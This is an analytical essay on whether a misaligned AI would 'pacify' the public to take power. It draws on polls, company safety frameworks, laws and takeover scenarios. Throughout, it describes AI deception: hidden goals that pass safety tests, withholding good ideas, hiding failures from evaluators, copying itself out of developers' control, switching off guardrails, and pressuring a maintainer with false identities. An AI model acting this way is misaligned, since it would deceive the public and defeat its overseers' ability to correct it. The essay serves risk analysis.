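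People would also have to believe the informer. Both the accuser and the accused might be more capable than the humans judging between them, and a company's AI could benefit from discrediting a competitor even if it had nothing true to report. Finnveden thinks people probably couldn't tell which AIs were misaligned once AIs passed some level of capability. Davidson expects that some evidence would be clear to anyone, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers or had withheld an answer it demonstrably knew. He concedes that a careful AI might choose only plans too complicated for another AI to denounce convincingly.

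False alarms would be a problem even with honest auditors. If one AI system in 20 were plotting something, and an auditing AI accused 90% of the plotters and 10% of the innocent systems, about two thirds of its accusations would be false. People who had investigated a few false accusations might ignore later ones. If a second auditor made its mistakes independently and accused the same system, the chance that the system was plotting would rise from 32% to 81%. Rival AIs are therefore most useful as a check when their developers built them differently, and when an accusation leads to something a person can examine, such as a payment or a file.

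### What the polls show about distrust

An AI trying to convince Americans that all is well would have to overcome their existing suspicion of AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an earlier Fox News survey, *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

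These worries cross party lines. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC in late September. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and that the heaviest users of AI wanted it too.

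Most people who worry about AI aren't thinking of an AI that pacifies them. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, partly because most think the United States has to develop it faster than China. The AIs in AI 2027 gain their military power by appealing to this fear of falling behind China.

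People in poorer countries are less worried about AI. The table gives median results from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), which covers 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries.

| Share of adults who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 40% | 31% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
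| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

The last row may explain some of the difference, because people who have heard little about AI may not have formed a view. Concern has also risen quickly among some of the people who know AI best. In Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited rose from 24% to 45% in one year in Sweden, and from 40% to 55% in two years in the United States.

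Other polls find more positive views of AI. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry is high in Western countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, helps reconcile these results. It finds that excitement and nervousness are almost equally common, and that the same person often feels both. When a poll makes such people choose one, a small change in the question can change their answer.

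Trust in governments varies even more. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A misaligned AI might deceive people more easily in a country where they trust the regulator, because it would only have to satisfy the regulator. But most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and such trust is scarce in the United States at least.

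### Whether people distrust the assistant they use

Someone can distrust AI companies and still believe what their own chatbot tells them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that people trust chatbots while distrusting the companies that make them, and that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. In a CIP survey of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, half trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest.

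These figures need some caution. People in many countries have little trust in their elected representatives, which makes them an easy comparison for AI to beat, and the survey averaged only about 15 people per country (1,058 people in 70 countries). The wording also matters, since only 38% in the same survey trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives would. Still, an assistant partly meets the requirement of premise 3 if half its users believe it is on their side.

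Americans say they trust AI less, but they use it more. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time was virtually unchanged, at only 21%. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, also finds that trust is falling while use rises.

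People who say they distrust AI may not be much better protected once they are using it. The conversations about conspiracy theories changed the minds of people who strongly distrusted AI, and participants in the policy experiments rarely noticed false claims. Distrust probably has more effect on what people are willing to ask AI. In Labow's report, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

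People also need a source they trust other than the AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44% of Americans trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Since 2024 that share has risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats. If a federal agency announced that a popular assistant was working against its users, roughly half the country might dismiss the warning, and which half would depend on who was president. General distrust can therefore help a misaligned AI, because it makes people doubt those who might expose the AI as well as the AI itself.

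Public distrust of AI can still be useful even if it doesn't extend to the assistant. A person who is very fond of a chatbot can vote for a candidate who promises to have it inspected, much as people who love their cars support crash tests. Turning this support into policy is difficult. In Labow's report, 39% of adults said they couldn't trust either party to do a good job on AI, and Navigator Research found that AI still ranks below inflation and the economy as a priority. An economic boom might remove those worries and leave voters more time for AI, or it might leave them with no wish to interfere.

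### What early failures can teach

Cruder systems may fail first, which could alert people to the danger from later ones. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an AI agent that used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a piece of software. The maintainer stopped it by refusing. Because the agent deliberately deceived a particular person to influence their decision, the case is a small example of what premise 3 describes. It is weak evidence about how the maintainer would have responded to an AI that had given them good advice for two years before asking for anything.

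A month later, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't always stop a leading company from shelving a major product because of how it behaves, at least when the evidence is clear and comes from the company's own staff.

Employees of AI companies are another check, and an open letter they published in July 2026 shows that some of them will go public together. In AI 2027, a whistleblower comes forward, but the committee still votes to carry on. Employees also can't report a problem they haven't noticed, and the AI in this argument would leave very few signs of one.

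These cases all concern systems whose faults were visible. A developer that withholds or retrains such systems is left with the ones that pass. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 misbehave openly, 5 behave perfectly but have a hidden goal, and 85 are fine. Good tests would remove the 10, but the 5 dangerous models would still be among the remaining 90. The proportion with a hidden goal would rise from 5% to 5.6%, while everyone's confidence in the remaining models would probably rise much more.

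We can't tell from the known cases how common such behaviour is. Three discovered attempts could mean a total of three or four if investigators find nine in ten, or about 30 if they find one in ten. Each discovery gives people a reason to look harder, which lowers a hidden AI's chance of going undetected for another year, but it doesn't necessarily alarm the public. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55% in March despite a summer of warnings about rogue agents.

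A patient AI might still reveal itself by withholding good ideas. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson proposed that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising technologies for protecting people from AI, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He doubted that a company would go to so much trouble.

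Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would persuade anyone. He compared the AI to OpenAI today, which could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power but isn't doing the things outside experts would rank highest. People can't agree whether this is sinister or an ordinary difference of opinion, so nothing happens. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Finnveden replied that the pressure on OpenAI comes from a few organisations. He thought that if a company's whole staff wanted the defences built, they would have a substantial effect on their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders who already trusted the AI and only a few junior employees who didn't. Davidson's test would therefore work best before pacification began.

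### What company policies cover

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that could be "misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The word "misused" implies that a person is using the model to manipulate others.

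Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A separate part on misalignment covers AI that speeds up AI research and a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. The company kept this arrangement in the next version, which an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates to 17 April 2026. A model that manipulated people for its own purposes would belong partly under misuse and partly under misalignment.

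The tests may be more useful than the categories. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such explicit instructions. The researchers then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and record how often the model tries to manipulate them and how well it succeeds. If a model often tried without explicit instructions, that would be a warning about the behaviour that the misuse category leaves out. A patient AI would not try to manipulate people in a test, though hiding how persuasive it could be might be harder. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

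OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The year before, it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the problem in other ways, including rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The rules for model behavior do cover manipulation that no user asked for. But OpenAI no longer had a persuasion score that could by itself hold up a release. About a year later, researchers found leading models more persuasive than champion debaters.

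### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. California, New York and China have passed rules for AI companions instead.

| Rule | Main requirements | Does it apply if no human ordered the manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, in force since February 2025 | No subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to | It can, because a harmful effect is enough |
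| New York, since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and a procedure for users who may harm themselves | The duties apply regardless, but they don't concern manipulation |
| California, since January 2026 | Disclosure that a companion is AI if users could be misled, a procedure for suicidal users, and extra protection for children | As in New York |
| China, since July 2026 | In the draft of December 2025: no emotional manipulation, and no product designed to create dependence or replace social life | Partly, since some clauses concern what the product does and others what its designers intended |

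The EU ban comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers techniques with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, and under the Act's preamble a company needn't have intended the harm. A company could therefore break the law if its chatbot learned manipulation from user ratings, as in the experiments with simulated users, even if nobody planned it. The fine can reach 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, which is a good reason to look for such behaviour.

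But the ban requires significant harm, and people who believe all is well would have trouble pointing to any. If people trust an AI with the power grid because it gave them excellent healthcare, a regulator would have no loss to measure until the AI misuses that control. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect the generals whom Agent-5 persuades in AI 2027.

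The EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable models goes a little further, asking signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of important decision-makers, and separately the risk that people lose control of a model. An assessor who considered the two risks together would be assessing something close to pacification. The code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it.

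American laws on AI companions focus on suicide and on users who forget that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder every three hours in long conversations, and California requires one for children. Even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial would rarely have seen such a reminder. An early version of California's bill came closer to addressing how a product could make people dependent. It would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part.

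China's rules seem to have had a larger effect on products. Shortly before they came into force, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. A government can evidently limit a popular form of AI within months. But the Chinese government itself writes posts to distract the public, so its rules are better evidence that states can control AI companions than that they will protect people's political attention.

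None of the rules for AI companions would do much to stop an AI that wanted influence over a government. It could advise a minister for years without posing as a friend or encouraging dependence, and the minister would already know it was a machine without being reminded.

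## Whether this is what happens by default

The argument that pacification would happen by default is that present trends already lead there. Feeds hold people's attention for hours, companion apps have tens of millions of users, and political staff use chatbots to write. AI companies also expect their products to make the economy grow. On this account, a misaligned AI behind familiar products would be enough, without a new weapon or a sudden leap in capability. A law against significant harm would do little to stop such an AI if it spent years making people's lives better.

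Commercial pressure pushes the same way. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes says that persuasion is a natural and profitable use for AI systems that are hard to align, and that developers can easily train them for it. Mowshowitz expects that companies will by default use what they know about each person to keep them engaged, much as social media companies did, "only more so".

The misaligned AI might also look like any other product. In the short story *A Friendly Face*, a company tests an AI personal assistant called Friendlyface before releasing it. The company's safety team and outside contractors try hard to make the assistant do something harmful, and fail. The safety team warns that a patient AI could pass the same tests.

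So anyone who expects something to interrupt this course of events should say what. "Somebody will notice" is a poor answer, because in this scenario people have years to notice and don't. But an AI takeover has never happened, so anyone who predicts one is also predicting a break with the past and should explain what would cause it.

### Whether the trends include an AI with a plan

Rising use of AI companions is evidence that an AI could have the means to pacify people, but not that any AI behind those companions has a goal of its own. The argument that AIs would develop such goals by default needs evidence of a separate trend, in which ordinary training produces systems that deceive people.

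Holden Karnofsky describes how this could happen in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*. The people who train AI are sometimes misinformed or confused, so they will sometimes penalise a system for accurate information and reward one that has fooled them into thinking things are going well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 projects fail and the evaluators detect only half of the failures that a system disguises. A system that admits its failures earns 90 rewards, while one that disguises them earns 95. Disguise still earns more unless the evaluators deduct more than one reward for each disguised failure they detect.

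This makes deception look like a normal product of training, and similar behavior appeared after only a few rounds in the experiments with simulated users. But a habit of hiding failures is far from a multi-year plan to gain power.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, thinks that today's models have only the first kind of problem, which he calls "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A model may follow the wording of a request but miss its intent, or may try so hard to finish a task that it ignores limits any person would have respected. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak adds that current models can already carry out long plans. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. He can't rule out that scheming will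 appear in more capable systems, but he expects to see warning signs first.

Barak offers this only as an impression. He acknowledges that some people think models already scheme too well to be caught, and that testing for scheming will become harder. He also works for a company that sells these models. Still, if he is right about current systems, the planner in the pacification story would be new, and the claim that the story only extends what already exists would be false.

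The essay also gives a reason to doubt that misalignment will stay at its present level. Once AI helps to build its successors, each generation is likely to be somewhat better or worse aligned than the last, since it would be a coincidence if alignment stayed exactly the same. A 10% increase in misalignment per generation would multiply it almost sevenfold in 20 generations, while a 10% decrease would reduce it to about an eighth. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink without new discoveries, but they would have to invest in doing so.

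A less sinister kind of planner is also possible. In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, imagines AIs that want something close to human flourishing but depart from it under extreme conditions. People may give them control before discovering the difference. One such AI wants people to have pleasure, so it puts them on opioids. An AI like this could have its own reasons for wanting people to be content, apart from gaining power. Slightly faulty training seems more likely to produce it than a patient conspirator. It might also be easier to catch, because it would have less to hide until it understood that people would object.

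### Backlash is a trend too

Distrust of AI, lawsuits, new laws and protests over jobs already exist alongside companion apps. Someone who projects ten more years of growth for the apps but leaves public distrust at today's level has assumed most of the conclusion.

Backlash may still fail to stop anything. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he worries that AI risk may resemble climate change in being diffuse, politically contested, and gradual at first and then sudden. Pacification would be an extreme case of this, because the AI would work to prevent any event that could raise the alarm. Job losses are more visible than this risk, so the backlash is likely to focus on them, and a government can respond by giving unemployed voters money without changing how AI is controlled.

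Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues describe this response in *A Medium Scenario*, the story of a social network full of AI-made videos and friends. When reported unemployment passes 10%, every American adult receives a $2,000 cheque, and the president quietly rejects a proposal to redistribute a fifth of the profits of AI and robotics companies. More cheques follow before the next election. When unemployment reaches 15%, the new president signs a basic income of $1,000 a month, funded partly by taxes with exemptions for AI companies. The payments give voters relief without reducing the companies' power.

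A satirical story about a man who wakes from a 21-year coma in 2045 imagines the opposite. People in love with their AI partners get AIs recognised as legal persons. Once AIs start taking jobs, politicians classify those from data centres abroad as immigrants and make them queue for visas, which stops most automation. Later, a law-abiding superintelligence wants to dismantle the planets for raw material, but Californian planning rules obstruct it. The story shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it is a good joke about extrapolation, because each absurd result comes from two trends interacting and nobody could have predicted it by extending either one alone.

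The collision could also do harm. Barak worries about wild swings between rapid deployment and popular revolt. He thinks that in the worst case, a country could restrict self-driving cars and medical AI while rushing to deploy autonomous weapons.

### Multiplying the conditions

A story often becomes more convincing as its author adds detail, although every detail is another thing that could turn out to be false. Suppose each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, a figure chosen only for illustration. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

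0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

It would be odd to call pacification the default at 17%, when there was an 83% chance that it wouldn't happen, though it could be the most likely single scenario if every other one had a lower probability.

The 17% is too low if the premises tend to be true together. Suppose AI is equally likely to become extremely capable or only moderately capable, and that each premise has a 95% chance of being true in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 40%, because extreme capability would make them all likely at once.

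However, premise 2 is probably less likely when AI is extremely capable, since open conflict is then less risky for the AI. If premise 2 has a 45% chance when AI is extremely capable and a 95% chance when it isn't, and the other four premises stay as before, the probability of all five drops to 20%, which removes nearly all the gain from linking the premises.

| How the premises are related | Chance that all five are true |
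|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 17% |
| All more likely if AI is extremely capable | 40% |
| The same, except that premise 2 becomes less likely | 20% |

The 17% figure also isn't the total risk of losing control, because that could happen in other ways. An AI could use force, or people could drift into dependence without any AI planning it. If there were a 20% chance of one of these happening whenever pacification didn't, the total risk would be about 33%. The objection that the pacification story has too many parts therefore addresses only one of the ways people could lose control.

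### Two meanings of "default"

"Default" can mean what happens if nobody acts, or what is most likely to happen. A car parked on a hill rolls away by default in the first sense but not the second, because drivers usually set the brake. The argument about pacification sometimes starts with the first meaning and ends with the second. For example, the absence of a law against something is good evidence about what will happen if nobody acts, but much weaker evidence about whether anybody will act.

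*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* calls its story of a deceived politician plausible in a world where nobody puts mitigations in place, which is different from predicting that it will happen. A prediction would also depend on how likely such a world is and how well mitigations would work. Suppose pacification has a 60% chance of succeeding if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 30% chance that nobody acts. Pacification would then be the default in the sense that it would probably succeed if nobody acted, but its overall probability would be about 22%.

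People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone may hear that the risk is only 22% and conclude that no action is necessary, when the figure is that low only because people will probably act.

The best defense of the default reasoning is that pacification makes inaction more likely, since contented people see no need to act. The parked car is different, because it doesn't make its driver any less likely to set the brake. But the AI can pacify people only after it has gained some influence over them. In the years before that, including the present, people would have to fail to act for some other reason, such as commercial pressure or fear of falling behind China.

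### How other writers expect things to go

Other accounts of the same transition start from many of the same trends but end differently. *Catastrophe through Chaos* is another useful comparison, along with *A Medium Scenario*, the satire and Barak's essay. It is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

| Account | Who holds power | Is the public calm? | What the author claims for it |
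|---|---|---|---|
| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | A stable oligarchy of company heads and politicians | Mostly, after years of protest | A plausible future, very probably wrong in some large respects |
| The satire | Nobody for long, since courts, companies, states and AIs obstruct one another | No | It is a joke about muddling through |
| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | A few people in AI companies, governments and armies, until something goes wrong | No, people are alarmed but powerless | The author's median scenario for a catastrophe, but not for the future as a whole |
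| Barak | Governments and AI companies in a secret race | No, people are frightened and angry | A rough example of how things could go badly, from someone who thinks they will probably go well |

Only *A Medium Scenario* ends with a contented public, and in it no AI takes over. By 2035 most Americans spend their days on the AI-made network. A third still nominally have jobs, but perhaps only a fifth of those do arguably real work. Medicine is advancing three times as fast as in the mid-2020s. One reader praised the scenario for relying on existing trends and assuming no breakthroughs. Arguments about what happens by default are meant to meet the same standard, and in this scenario the trends lead to a comfortable life under human oligarchs.

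The scenario depends on AI progress levelling off. In it, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models in spring 2027, and further gains are slow and expensive. One author called this limit plausible but far from certain. The refuted conjecture that Barak mentions is evidence against such a limit, although a model can be brilliant at mathematics and still be worse than many people at other things.

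Readers also doubted that everyone would stay absorbed. In the story, the birth rate falls to nearly 0.1 children per woman. One reader replied that a group that kept having children, for instance for religious reasons, would grow exponentially. If 1% of people kept having two children per couple, and their descendants did the same, those descendants would make up about 80% of the people born two generations later. A small minority can therefore undo a general trend, but this would take half a century or more, and a misaligned AI might need only a few years.

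Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also see a reason to expect pacification in the lack of visible civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy, which contains billions of planets that might support life. They suggest that intelligent species may usually invent technology that leaves them too content to explore space. This is the most literal version of the claim that pacification happens by default, but the evidence for it is weak, because life may simply be rare. The lack of visible civilisations also counts against an AI takeover. As they point out, a superintelligence would probably spread across the galaxy, so if such takeovers were normal we should expect to see the results.

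*Catastrophe through Chaos* starts closer to the pacification argument. Its author used to regard something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*, with more scheming, as the default way for AI to go wrong. He now expects a chaotic scenario in which three or more companies stay within six months of one another, and AI agents regularly try to deceive their users or switch off their own guardrails. People keep using the agents because the benefits outweigh the damage and no single failure is bad enough to make them stop. The typical citizen dislikes AI but votes on other issues. Then many dangers grow at once, including war, a terrorist attack, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and a rogue AI, and one of them causes an irreversible catastrophe.

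If a misaligned AI exists in this world, it has an incentive to tell everyone how dangerous it would be to come second in the race. Making people more afraid would keep the race going, so the AI would have no need to keep them calm.

Barak likewise guesses that if things go badly, there will be no single cause. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and their anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government panics and withholds new models from the public, so only the companies' own researchers and national security agencies can use the best systems. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one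 side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* and Barak's example, people are unhappy and still can't prevent the disaster. An AI that could rely on people being this powerless would gain little from spending years carefully reassuring them. However, the four accounts are not a representative sample, and in the race ending of AI 2027, the public is content while AI is in control.

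### Whether people would hold the power instead

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect power to end up with a few people rather than with AI. AI companies have owners who want the profits. If an AI spent the money on its own projects, shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians would all lose out and have a reason to object. For AI to end up in control, all of them would have to miss what was happening or be unable to stop it. Defenders reply that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that an owner who notices a problem may not be able to fix it without losing to competitors.

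History supports the critics, since many people have seized power and no AI has. An ambitious politician with an obedient AI could also use every method in the pacification story, and the politician's ambition would need no special explanation. In *A Medium Scenario*, the leading AI company sells very effective personalised advertisements to one presidential campaign, while those it sells to the rival campaign don't work, for unexplained reasons. A court orders equal access, and the head of the company ignores the order.

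Barak gives reasons to think AI would make such a seizure easier. If a government ordered an AI system to go after its opponents, the system would not leak, resign or blow the whistle as a human official might. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to keep up. He doesn't want AIs that refuse orders on moral grounds to be the main safeguard, partly because an AI in a classified system has too little information to judge what it is taking part in. Instead, he wants the press, the courts and ordinary citizens to have capable AI of their own.

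None of this establishes how likely a human seizure of power is. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a future in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. A human seizure of power can also merge with an AI takeover. A ruler who depended on an AI for intelligence reports, policing and advice might stay in office long after the AI had started making the important decisions.

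It matters which danger people consider the default, because the remedies conflict. People who fear a misaligned AI have a reason to restrict the best models to a few trusted organisations, but this would give those organisations the advantage a would-be autocrat needs. Barak warns about this conflict and prefers narrow limits on specific, measurable risks.

### Whether a very capable AI would bother

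People who expect AI to become most capable tend to see pacification as unnecessary. An AI that could design weapons, break into any computer system and build its own machines could win quickly, and would have no reason to spend ten years pacifying people with better television. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story of this kind, which Barak summarises. An AI called Sable manipulates its own training to protect its goals and copies itself out of its developer's control. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. Sable gets this help by terrifying people rather than pacifying them. It uses the resources to become more intelligent, and eventually pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology that make the Earth uninhabitable.

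The objection is convincing for an AI that can do all this, since waiting helps only an AI that might lose a fight today. Pacification therefore suits only an AI that can plan for years and influence a society but cannot win by force.

How long an AI stays within that range depends on how fast it improves. If its chance of winning by force rose from 5% to 95% in six months, it would hardly have time to pacify people, and the economy would not have time to make them rich. If the rise took ten years, there would be plenty of time for both. Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic than the story of Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. But AI 2027's race ending is also fast, and its AI needs officials to trust it for months before it needs the public to be content for years.

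The need for human workers could keep an AI within the range for longer. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asked what an AI that still needed people would do with its power, and how the result would differ from a chief executive who fixed a set of values and convinced everyone to live by them. The commenter who expected such an AI to declare alignment solved and speed up robot production replied that it would then take over. A real solution, the commenter added, would probably lead to much the same events except for the takeover. News of a breakthrough followed by a rush to build robots would therefore fit either a real solution or a false one, and people could tell which it was only if someone independent of the AI could check the breakthrough.
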